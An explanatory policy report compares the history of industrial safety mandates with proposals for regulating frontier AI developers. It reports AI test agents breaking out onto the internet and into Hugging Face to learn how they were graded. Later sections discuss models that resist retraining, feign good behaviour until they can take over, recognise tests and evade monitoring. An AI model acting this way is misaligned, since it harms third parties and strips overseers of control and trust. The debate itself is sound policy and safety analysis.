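# What the history of industrial safety mandates does and does not tell us about AI developers

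## How older industries came to adopt safety features

A safety mandate is a law that requires every product or firm in a market to meet a stated safety standard. Governments have placed mandates on cars, airliners, nuclear reactors and much else, often against the wishes of companies that expected high costs and indifferent customers. Many of these measures are now so familiar that few people think of them as regulation. People who debate regulating the very capable general-purpose AI that a handful of companies are building draw opposite lessons from this history. Some expect AI companies to follow the same path as carmakers, who fought safety rules and later advertised their compliance. Others think cars and AI models have too little in common for the history of one to guide policy on the other.

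### Four routes into a market

A safety measure can spread through an industry in four ways, and a mandate is only one of them.

Adoption is voluntary when a firm uses a safety measure before any law requires it. The firm may hope to win customers or prevent a stricter rule, or its engineers may have argued for the measure successfully. Published ratings influence buyers. A public agency or an insurers' institute tests competing products and publishes the scores, and firms then compete to improve them. The US government has rated new cars this way since 1979 (Kahane 2015, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*). Liability allows an injured person to sue the maker, so a maker that expects to lose such suits has a reason to fix the product before it harms anyone. A mandate compels all firms at once, including those that would not have acted under pressure from buyers or courts.

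In practice, regulation, lawsuits and market pressure act together, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of them led an industry to adopt a safety feature. Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* traces fifty years of rules from the US car-safety agency. In its first years the agency tried to force carmakers to adopt new technology, but since about 2000 its rules have mostly required features that carmakers were already installing, sometimes in nearly all new vehicles. Mashaw and Harfst think lawsuits and market pressure might have spread some of these features anyway, but also that people may have died because the agency waited for the industry. So if a feature is both universal and compulsory, that is weak evidence that the law made it universal.

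### The seat belt, from option to habit

Doctors and crash researchers were the first to argue for seat belts. Until the 1950s, the accepted view was that drivers caused accidents and that cars were already as safe as their makers could build them. A research group at Cornell's medical school helped the Indiana State Police collect crash data, and a 1952 report linked most fatal rural crashes to people being thrown from the car. This account comes from *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of the airbag by a former insurance executive. The insurers' institute that supported his work had campaigned for airbags, and he does not claim to be neutral, but he takes his dates from hearings and newspapers of the time.

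In 1955 the American College of Surgeons called on carmakers to include adequate safety belts in their designs. All four large US manufacturers offered belts as an option by the end of that year. Ford advertised them in 1956, and Volvo fitted shoulder belts from 1959, but most American cars still left the factory without belts.

State law pushed carmakers towards fitting seat belts. After New York passed a belt law in 1961, the major manufacturers announced that all 1962 models would have anchorages, the fixing points for a lap belt, though not the belts themselves. Soon afterwards they agreed to make front lap belts standard from January 1964. No federal rule required this, so it was voluntary, but only in a limited sense, because they were mass-producing cars for a national market and different rules in different states would have been a serious nuisance.

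Meanwhile, annual motor vehicle deaths rose from 38,000 in 1960 and 1961 to 53,000 in 1966, according to Albaum. The Senate opened hearings in 1965, and late that year the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the industry's designs. General Motors, which faced numerous lawsuits over its Corvair model, hired detectives to find out whether Nader had a financial stake in the lawsuits. The news got out, the company's president apologised in public, and the industry's resistance to a federal law weakened. Both houses passed the bill unanimously, and President Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966.

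The U.S. National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards for new vehicles and banned the sale or import of any vehicle that did not meet them. Under the Act, meeting a standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law", so an injured driver could still win a lawsuit against a carmaker that had complied.

The first standards followed in January 1967. One required lap and shoulder belts in the outer front seats and lap belts in every other position. Howe, in a history of Connecticut's belt laws, dates the federal requirement from 1 January 1968. General Motors objected to the shoulder belt, citing crash films in which unbelted people in the back flew forward into the heads of belted people in the front. Volvo answered with a study of 28,000 Swedish crashes in which nobody wearing its lap-and-shoulder belt had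 died below 60 mph, while unbelted people had died at speeds as low as 12 mph.

The mandate put seat belts in cars, but most people did not wear them. Observers in the late 1960s found about a fifth of motorists wearing a lap belt. For 1974 models the regulator required an interlock, a device that stopped the engine from starting until the front belts were fastened. Belt use was about 67 percent in those cars, compared with 28 percent in the previous year's models, according to figures in the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). But many owners disconnected the device, and Congress soon barred the regulator from requiring it.

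Legally requiring drivers to wear seat belts finally worked. In 1984 the Secretary of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in automatic restraints, meaning airbags or belts that fasten themselves. The order could be dropped if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt-use laws by April 1989. This gave carmakers a strong reason to lobby for such laws, and they did so on a large scale. New York's law, the first in the country, took effect on 1 December 1984. The states never met the condition for dropping the order, but by 1992 belt-use laws covered 93 percent of Americans, according to the Transportation Research Board.

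Seat belt use among drivers rose from 11 percent in 1980 to 49 percent in 1990, according to federal health figures cited by Marist Poll. By 2024, 91.2 percent of people in the front seats of cars wore belts, according to a national survey quoted by GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices.

Three of the four routes played a part in this account. Carmakers acted first, partly with state legislatures in mind. One of them, frightened by lawsuits, made a blunder that helped the bill, and the mandate then put belts in every seat of every new car. Ratings played no part, because the government didn't begin scoring crash tests until eleven years after belts became compulsory.

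### AI developers and the rules they face

In this argument, frontier developers correspond to carmakers. They are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Most frontier developers keep their best models on their own computers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025.

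In this report, an evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might give a model a hundred programs with known security flaws and count how many it breaks into. The alignment tax is what a developer gives up in money, time or performance to make a model safer. If extra safety training delays a launch by two months, the sales lost in those months are part of the tax. The equivalent for a carmaker in 1964 was the price of two lap belts.

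At the start of December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Frontier developers instead face a mix of state law, European law and one voluntary promise.

| Rule | Date | A main duty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
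| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applicable since 2 August 2025 | For the most capable models, evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Signed 29 September 2026 | Maintain internal controls and engage an outside auditor |

Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. The White House accord differs in kind from the other entries because a company can break it without breaking the law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes companies agreeing to supervise themselves.

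These rules require developers to write and publish documents, report incidents and, in Europe, reduce serious risks. Unlike seat-belt mandates, they do not set a level of safety performance that a model must reach before it can be sold. The European duty comes closest, but it leaves developers to work out how much reduction is adequate.

The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting), introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would add federal rules for AI developers. According to the Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would apply only to developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model.

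The dispute is over state laws, because the bill as introduced would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released an outline that makes the federal rule a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text was still unpublished. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves her odds, but if the bill does not pass before the old Congress ends in January, she would have to reintroduce it.

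By the mid-1960s, carmakers had come to see a federal safety standard as tolerable because they faced the prospect of differing state laws. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, where a federal standard existed, a state could keep its own standard for the same aspect of a vehicle only if it was identical to the federal one.

### Five conditions for a mandate

The seat belt mandate succeeded partly because of what belts are and how people sell cars, so its lessons apply to AI only if the same conditions hold. A successful product mandate requires five conditions, and the 1966 Act points to most of them. It required each standard to be practicable, to meet a need for safety and to be "stated in objective terms", and it gave the government power over what reached the market.

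1. Countable harm. Without a count, nobody can show that a rule is needed or, later, that it worked. Road deaths had an annual national total, and everyone in the debate of 1966 could see that it had risen by well over a third in five years.

2. A known remedy. A regulator can order firms to do only what somebody knows how to do. Carmakers had been selling lap belts for more than a decade when the Act passed, and laboratory work on deceleration had explained why holding a person in place saves lives.

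3. A test for compliance. An inspector can look into a car and see whether the belts are there. This was easier than Congress had planned, because it wanted standards that set a required performance and left the design to the maker. The agency admitted that research did not yet allow it to write such a standard for restraints, so it named the device instead. That shortcut is open to a regulator only when the second condition holds.

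4. A stable product. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) argues that a technology must be fairly mature, and its performance consistent and measurable, before an agency can write a traditional safety standard for it. The lap belt had barely changed in ten years, and the Act's normal notice period, between 180 days and a year, suited an industry that brought out new models annually.

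5. Control over who may sell. A rule that binds only some sellers punishes the ones who obey it. The Act covered every new car on the US market, foreign or domestic; customs officers could turn away a non-conforming import, and a seller risked a fine of up to $1,000 for each vehicle.

These five conditions can be met to different degrees. Even for cars, the crash data were rough at first. The federal census of fatal crashes dates only from 1975, as Kahane notes, so the lawmakers of 1966 relied on totals and scattered local studies. The conditions also concern only what a manufacturer must put into a product, not whether people use it. All five were in place in 1968, when four in five motorists still didn't wear their seat belts.

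The other three routes have different requirements. A rating works only if buyers trust the score and care about it. Liability works only if a victim can trace an injury to a particular product, and voluntary adoption happens only if a firm expects to benefit. An industry could fail several of the five conditions and still adopt safety features through one of these routes.

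## The case for treating AI like cars and aircraft

People who think industrial history applies to AI disagree about what to do. Two computer scientists at Princeton would regulate AI mainly where people use it, such as on roads and in hospitals. The head of a leading AI company wants the government to be able to stop the release of a dangerous model. A law professor thinks nobody yet knows enough to write good mandates, and would start by paying developers to work on safety.

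### Races to cut safety

The Princeton argument comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that will transform society over decades while people stay in control of it. On this view, it is reasonable to fear that AI companies will sacrifice safety to beat each other, but the problem is old and governments know how to deal with it.

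In such a race, careful companies lose business to careless ones, so they have to cut corners too. Narayanan and Kapoor call this extremely common in industrial history. Their examples are steamboats in the nineteenth century; mining and meatpacking in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries; and aviation and fire safety in garment factories in the early twentieth century.

They explain all of these races by the same mechanism. To use invented figures, suppose a steamboat owner can repair a boiler for $1,000, and that skipping the repair adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of an explosion that would do $500,000 of harm. The repair prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth making. But if the owner would lose only a $50,000 boat, while the passengers and their families bear the rest, the repair costs him $1,000 and saves him an expected $500, so he skips it. A rival who makes the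 repair has to charge higher fares, and passengers won't pay them because they can't judge the state of a boiler. People buying meat or deciding whether to work in a mine had the same difficulty.

Regulation ends the race by changing the owner's incentives. An inspector can keep the boat in port, a court can make the owner compensate the families, and a public certificate can show passengers which boilers are sound. Narayanan and Kapoor say "the race goes away" once firms have to bear the costs of their own safety practices.

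The mechanism is plausible, but the list of industries is weak evidence that regulation reliably ends such races. The essay names the industries in a single sentence and doesn't trace what happened in any of them. It gives no example of a race that continued despite regulation, or of one that ended without it, so a reader can't tell how often either happens. Nor does it say how long regulation took to work or how many people died in the meantime, though by its own dates the trouble in mining extended over parts of two centuries.

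Narayanan and Kapoor also admit an exception for a company so big that an accident could do far more damage than it could pay for. As with the steamboat owner, a court cannot make the company pay more than it has, and it is little consolation that the company will eventually go out of business. They see this as a reason to prevent one company from gaining so much power and to make society better at absorbing shocks.

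Their argument concerns companies competing to deploy AI applications. They worry much less about races to develop AI methods, and they think countries have little reason to compete by accepting more accident risk, because accidents mostly hurt people at home. So they want separate rules for each sector, much as road and air travel already have separate regulators. In 2025, this argument supported regulating a hospital that used a model to diagnose patients more than regulating the frontier developer that trained the model.

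### Four self-driving car companies

For evidence that AI companies respond to the same pressures, Narayanan and Kapoor turn to self-driving cars and compare four firms.

| Company | Approach to safety | Position in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cautious deployment, voluntary openness about safety | Ahead on safety and in the market |
| Cruise | More aggressive deployment, worse safety outcomes | Due to shut down that year, after losing its licence |
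| Uber | Notoriously lax | Had sold its self-driving unit |
| Tesla | Aggressive, with critics accusing it of testing on its customers | Facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny |

They find a strong correlation between safety and market success, and add, "We think that these correlations are causal." They argue that losing its licence did much to put Cruise behind Waymo. For Uber, they say only that safety was a factor in the failure.

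This is a lot to conclude from four firms, especially as the essay leaves Tesla's result open, so the correlation rests on three. The comparison relies on press reports, and something other than safety could explain the result. Waymo's owner, Google's parent company Alphabet, is rich enough to pay for both slow testing and years of losses. Wealth can't fully explain the result, though, since Cruise also had a wealthy owner, General Motors. A firm that already has better technology may also find it easier to be both safe and successful.

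Cruise is the most informative of the four cases, but it mainly shows what a regulator can do. Cruise fell behind after it lost its licence, a loss that would have hurt it even if its customers had been happy. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the role of regulation as "small but helpful", which seems too modest given their own account of Cruise. Frontier developers have no comparable licence to lose in the United States, so the self-driving comparison is a better argument for giving a regulator the power to revoke one than for trusting the market. Narayanan and Kapoor would resist this conclusion, because they oppose licences for building or distributing powerful models. They think regulation should apply to particular uses of AI, and a permit to run driverless cars on public streets covers one such use.

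They also describe social media, where the pressures worked badly. A kind of AI selects the posts in a feed, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on such software more heavily. Companies arguably neglected safety, the market did not correct them and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor partly blame the difficulty of attributing harm. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian, investigators can usually trace the crash to the car, and the company's reputation suffers at once. It is very hard to say whether any feed contributed to the depression of a teenager who uses several platforms, and the research remains contested. Transport has also had more than a century to develop standards.

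They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, which narrows their argument considerably. Liability can make a firm pay for an accident only if someone can show that the firm caused it, and a regulator needs similar evidence to revoke a licence. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudulent email usually can't tell whether an AI model wrote it, let alone whose model it was.

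### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

The journalist Derek Thompson summarised part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view as the claim that new technologies normally go through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. He accepted much of what they said about jobs, but thought AI's dangers were unusual enough to justify restricting what companies may release. They replied in May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that such limits would restrict companies because of harms that may never happen, and would burden toolmakers for what criminals might do with their tools. They would rather protect the likely targets. For example, governments could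 help hospitals and power grids find their security flaws, and could improve the screening of orders for synthetic biological material.

Critics of the comparison with cars and aircraft can point to encryption software, whose history suggests a different lesson about regulation. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

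Narayanan and Kapoor can consistently want companies to pay for accidents, as in the argument about steamboats, while opposing release limits aimed at criminals. The steamboat owner's own boiler kills the passengers, whereas a criminal who misuses a model makes a separate decision to do harm. This distinction is harder to apply when the model itself carries out the attack.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing hundreds of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, when the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. They were trying to find out how the test was graded. A commentary from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compares this to an industrial accident. Hugging Face had never agreed to bear the risk of OpenAI's tests and was "simply downwind", as a town might be of a chemical plant.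 Narayanan and Kapoor blamed the old races on the same kind of cost-shifting, with steamboat owners in the position that a frontier developer occupies here.

Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position in September. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, before its public release. They now want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their AI agents do, and they call for standards on how the companies are run.

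The race argument still holds, and in one respect it looks stronger. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which would mean a company had a remedy and didn't use it. Whom the argument covers has changed, because a frontier developer can now harm strangers before it sells anything.

They still draw some comfort from the episode, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while they were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. That is encouraging, though agents that hide their traces well would not appear in the evidence.

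### An aviation regulator for AI

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he says the best analogy for AI at present is to cars, aircraft and drugs. All three are essential to a modern economy, and all three can kill large numbers of people if designed or operated badly. He would model AI regulation on agencies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

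His proposal has five parts:

- A qualified third party must test every model above a certain threshold of computing power. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other dangers.
- The government can block or deter the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks in those four areas, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
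- The testers can be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
- Developers of advanced models must protect the trained parameters from theft, test their own defences regularly and work with the government against major attackers.
- Developers must promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

Amodei wants the government to be able to step in before an AI system is released, and only two of his three comparisons fit that proposal. Aircraft and drugs need approval in advance. The 1966 Act let carmakers sell a new car without prior government approval, so long as it met the standards, so he is asking for considerably more than the Act required.

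Thalidomide shows why someone might want a regulator to have the power to hold back a product. According to *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, an essay from May 2026, the US drug regulator gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist. Doctors in dozens of countries were already prescribing the drug for morning sickness. Kelsey was worried by its effects on adults' nerves and wanted to know how it crossed the placenta. Each time the manufacturer pressed her to approve it, she asked for more data. In countries that had approved the drug, it left at least 10,000 children with severe birth defects. Kelsey had no proof of those defects when she refused, so her decision was precautionary. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust release limits because they are precautionary, but Kelsey had a specific worry that further research could settle. Her refusal is also a single success, and people who suffer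 because a regulator held back a useful drug are much harder to count.

Amodei did not always favour binding rules. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but unclear what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. With a fixed list of requirements, he says, items that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company can correct its own policy fairly easily, but amending a statute takes longer. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, including SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. That information could guide stricter laws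 later.

He thinks that time has come. His main evidence is Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which he says showed that frontier models can endanger the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. But his earlier worry about fixed lists still applies to a law that names four areas of risk, because Congress would have to act to add a fifth.

Drug regulation is an awkward model for him for another reason. Later in the same essay he complains that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. He wants the process to go faster for medicines that AI helps to discover. Frontier developers release new models far more often than that, so he must want an AI regulator that can reject products as a drug regulator does, but decides much faster.

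Amodei says he would abandon the comparison if the most powerful systems came to look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity as a whole. Severe biological risks could make AI that dangerous, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology and a catastrophe could be much worse than a cyberattack. He expects AI would then need more aggressive rules, but he doesn't want to write them yet, for the same reason he didn't want binding rules in 2024. This is the weakest point in the plan, because waiting for the danger to take shape may leave too little time to respond. He complains that Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks AI could change completely in that time.

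### Whether strict rules protect Anthropic

The obvious objection is that Anthropic would benefit. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted renewed accusations that the company wants strict rules to lock in its dominance or uses frightening scenarios as marketing. The article also said that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington at the time.

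The first accusation rests on a real mechanism. If independent testing cost $5 million per model, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a new competitor might struggle. Amodei's computing threshold would exempt small developers, but not a newcomer trying to train a model as powerful as Anthropic's, which is the kind of newcomer Anthropic has most reason to fear.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry but don't accuse anyone of bad faith. They argue that limiting who may build or distribute powerful AI concentrates the market. If thousands of products depend on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, and they give the example of the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. With fewer developers, fewer researchers would also have the access that good safety work requires. Amodei does not propose capping the number of developers, so how far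 this argument applies to his proposal depends on how expensive the tests are and how often the government blocks a model.

Anthropic's motive doesn't settle whether the rules are good. Carmakers had selfish reasons to lobby for belt-use laws in the 1980s, and the laws still worked. It would be sensible to give developers no say in choosing the tests and testers, whether or not Amodei is sincere.

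### Rewards before mandates

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, writes in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) that "we do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI." He is referring to the lap-and-shoulder belt that Volvo let its competitors copy, and he hopes an American AI company will do something similar. But a regulator can't require a device that nobody has invented, and he thinks most AI safety technology hasn't been invented yet.

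Some precautions already seem sensible to him, such as not releasing a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon. Safety in general is harder to measure. Studies have found that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can build a more capable model, do no extra work on safety and still report better safety scores. A mandate based on such scores would reward developers for making models more capable, even if they did nothing to make them safer.

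Arbel also had a political reason for proposing rewards. In April 2026 he saw little appetite in Washington for mandates and strong industry pressure against them, whereas senators could support a tax credit without arguing for restrictions on American companies. He may have been a little too pessimistic, since the FRONTIER Act, with its compulsory audits, appeared three months later. He doesn't regard rewards as a replacement for mandates. If rewards spread good practices, courts could later use those practices to decide what "reasonable care" means in negligence cases, or regulators could turn them into specific requirements.

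Arbel's main proposal is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. That law gave drug companies a tax incentive to work on rare diseases, and hundreds of treatments won approval in the following decades. The companies already had plenty of money, and the credit led them to spend more of it on rare diseases. Arbel thinks AI developers need the same kind of incentive to work on safety. He writes that OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but gave the team only 1% or 2%.

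Arbel would also encourage businesses to choose certified models, perhaps with a tax credit worth 10% of their bill. Developers with a strong safety record would get priority for federal contracts and faster security clearances. Patents could help companies recover the money they spend inventing safety techniques, which competitors can otherwise copy for free. Arbel would let the inventor charge a modest royalty but not refuse anyone a licence.

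Prestige is another possible incentive. The Baldrige Award, which the US government created in 1987 to recognise quality in business, carries no cash prize, yet an analysis for the government put its benefits at about 820 times its costs. Arbel suggests a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, on condition that they publish some of their safety methods or tools. He also cites a voluntary workplace-safety programme whose members have injury rates about half their industries' averages. But recognition may not have made those firms safer, since firms with good records are the most likely to apply.

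Some of these rewards share the problem that makes Arbel wary of mandates. The government can fund research or honour a discovery without knowing what a safe model looks like, but before it can give a tax credit for certified models, someone has to decide which models deserve a certificate. Arbel wants certificates to cover qualities such as resistance to deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developer's aims. He accepts that the criteria would be incomplete at first, and would update them once or twice a year. But if a government agency can write criteria good enough for a tax credit, it isn't obvious why it couldn't write a modest mandate.

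Arbel regards gaming as the most serious objection to research subsidies, because a company could claim the subsidy for work that really makes its models more capable. He would require audits. He also argues that developers already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability, so risking their reputations for a modest subsidy would be irrational. That argument doesn't quite answer the objection, because a developer could relabel work it was going to do anyway, without diverting any money, and the public would pay for nothing new.

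He has more confidence in prestige, because he thinks a company can't consistently fake the technical achievement needed to top a public safety leaderboard. But if safety scores rise with general ability, the most capable model could rank first without any special effort on safety. The medal looks more robust, since expert judges could ask what a team had discovered.

### Who should have to prove what

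*Unsafe at Any Algorithm* draws the most sweeping argument from the history. It argues that industries resist regulation in a recognisable sequence. They deny there is a problem, then say nobody knows enough to regulate it, then say customers will demand safety if they want it. After the law passes, they find that compliance costs less than they predicted and start to advertise their safety features. The essay concludes that people who trust the market to make AI safe should have to explain "why this time is different from every other time".

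The best part of this argument is its explanation of market failure. Buyers can't reward a safety feature they can't judge, and someone choosing a sedative can't tell whether it crosses the placenta. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about the industries on their list. Anyone who expects competition alone to make AI safe needs to explain how customers will recognise a safer model.

But "every other time" goes too far. Congress soon abandoned the seat-belt interlock of 1974, which many owners had disconnected. Critics of the limits on encryption also had a point. A fair record of past regulation has to include the rules governments withdrew as well as the ones people now take for granted.

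The sequence is also a poor guide to who is arguing in good faith. "We do not know enough yet" is one of its stages, and industries have used it to delay. But Amodei said much the same about binding AI rules in 2024, as did Arbel about mandates in 2026, and both were proposing other ways to make AI safer. Whether they were right depends on what people knew about AI at the time, and we can't learn that from how carmakers behaved in the 1960s. Someone who thinks AI needs a different kind of rule from cars hasn't claimed that the market will make it safe, so the essay's challenge doesn't apply to them.

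## Two cases against using industrial history as a guide

Critics reject the comparison with cars and aircraft for opposite reasons. Some think the history is too comforting, because industries became safe by learning from accidents, and a bad enough AI accident might leave nobody alive to learn from it. Others think that admirers of safety mandates focus on successes like the seat belt and overlook the harm that government caution has done.

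### Learning from wrecks

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) presents the history of steamboat safety law as a lesson for AI. Congress passed a vague law in 1838 and a more detailed one in 1852. In 1865 a boilermaker refused to patch a boiler on the steamboat *Sultana* without more extensive repairs, then gave in to pressure from the crew. The overloaded boat exploded, probably killing more than 1,700 people. A third law, in 1871, created a national inspection service that could license engineers and limit passenger numbers. Congress never had to overhaul steamboat safety so thoroughly again, so by Lindsey's dates it took 33 years to get the law right.

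Coal miners waited longer for regulation. Doctors had identified black lung by the mid-nineteenth century, but the federal government did not regulate coal dust until 1969, according to the Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). The column argues that regulation almost always arrives well after the damage.

Industries could learn this slowly because every disaster left plenty of people alive to change the rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think AI developers can't count on that. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. They divide its development into two periods, separated by a gap. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After the gap,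 it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap," they write, in a passage that Adler quotes in a review of the book, but those ideas have to work afterwards, on the first try.

The book's online supplement, which includes *Resources for Chapter 10*, explains why a good test result from the first period might mean little in the second. Suppose you are thinking of making your colleague Bob dictator of your country, so you try him out as pretend dictator of your town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, so you have learned little about what he would do with an army. A reader quotes this passage in the discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a developer could try to trick an AI into believing it had a real chance to take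 over, but the developer would then be relying on an untested theory of how the AI thinks and how its thinking will change as it becomes more powerful.

### Two space probes and a line of forts

Engineers ordinarily cope with surprises by repairing things after they break, testing them in advance, or introducing them gradually. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) uses historical failures to argue that none of these methods is dependable when a project gets only one attempt.

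NASA built the Viking 1 lander to receive software updates by radio. The lander had been working on Mars for six years when, in November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. A developer that plans to retrain a misbehaving model has a similar problem if the model can resist retraining.

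NASA lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, built up in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the chemistry and had experience from earlier probes, but even a vacuum-chamber test on Earth wouldn't have reproduced eleven months of weightlessness.

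Yudkowsky answers people who expect AI to improve gradually with the example of the Maginot Line, the forts France built along its borders after the First World War. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give the French time to bring up troops. The Germans got through faster. Their battalions crossed the border one after another, so the invasion was gradual in a sense, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between battalions.

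Yudkowsky chose these cases because they failed, but Viking 1 also landed successfully and ran for years without a technician touching it. A commenter on *Irretrievability* points out that the German attack through the Ardennes was also a single attempt, and it worked. Having only one attempt makes failure likely only if the people making it also understand the problem poorly. Yudkowsky and Soares do claim this about AI researchers. They accept that engineers with strong theories sometimes succeed on the first attempt, but say that AI researchers have no such theories.

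The early history of flight partly supports them. *If a technology may introduce catastrophic risks, how do you develop it?* says that the Wright brothers had no adequate theory either and learned by trial and error. But they worked out how to control an aircraft before they added a motor. Samuel Langley, who had more money and a head start, worked on power first, and his last machine crashed into the Potomac River. Yudkowsky could fairly say that AI developers are following Langley, and that their failure would endanger everyone.

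### Earning trust on smaller jobs

In the discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher replies that nobody will promote Bob straight from pretend dictator to real one. AI models already do short programming tasks. Later models will do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager, and one might eventually run a town or a province. To surprise everyone at the end, all these Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. A model that wanted power would also have to be content to let a later model seize it. The researcher thinks it much more likely that failures would appear early and grow, so if people still lost control, they would have "had many shots and missed them all."

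The July break-in at Hugging Face, an early and very public failure, fits this prediction.

The counter-argument is that an AI that wants power has a good reason to behave until it can win. An intern who is planning a coup and knows it would fail today will do excellent work. So the value of a clean record depends on how often a dishonest model would slip. Suppose, using invented figures, that you think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dishonest, and it then passes ten promotions in a row. An honest model would always pass. If a dishonest one had a 90 percent chance of passing each time, your suspicion should fall to about 4 percent. If it had a 99 percent chance, your suspicion should fall only to about 9 percent. A model that can recognise a test would pass even more easily.

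Fixing the failures that do appear might help less than it seems to. Another participant in the discussion says that a developer could improve its monitoring after every failure and still not know whether it would catch a model that waits until it can take over. The conclusive test comes only at that point, and a developer that fails it doesn't get to try again.

Commenters under *Irretrievability* quote Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith, two researchers who have criticised Yudkowsky's emphasis on the first critical try, as saying that experiments and non-fatal failures will still teach us about alignment. Yudkowsky accepts this but denies that we will learn enough. They disagree about how much knowledge carries over from weak systems to powerful ones, and stories about Mars probes can't settle that. In the discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one optimist makes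 the fair point that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions doesn't by itself show that anything will break.

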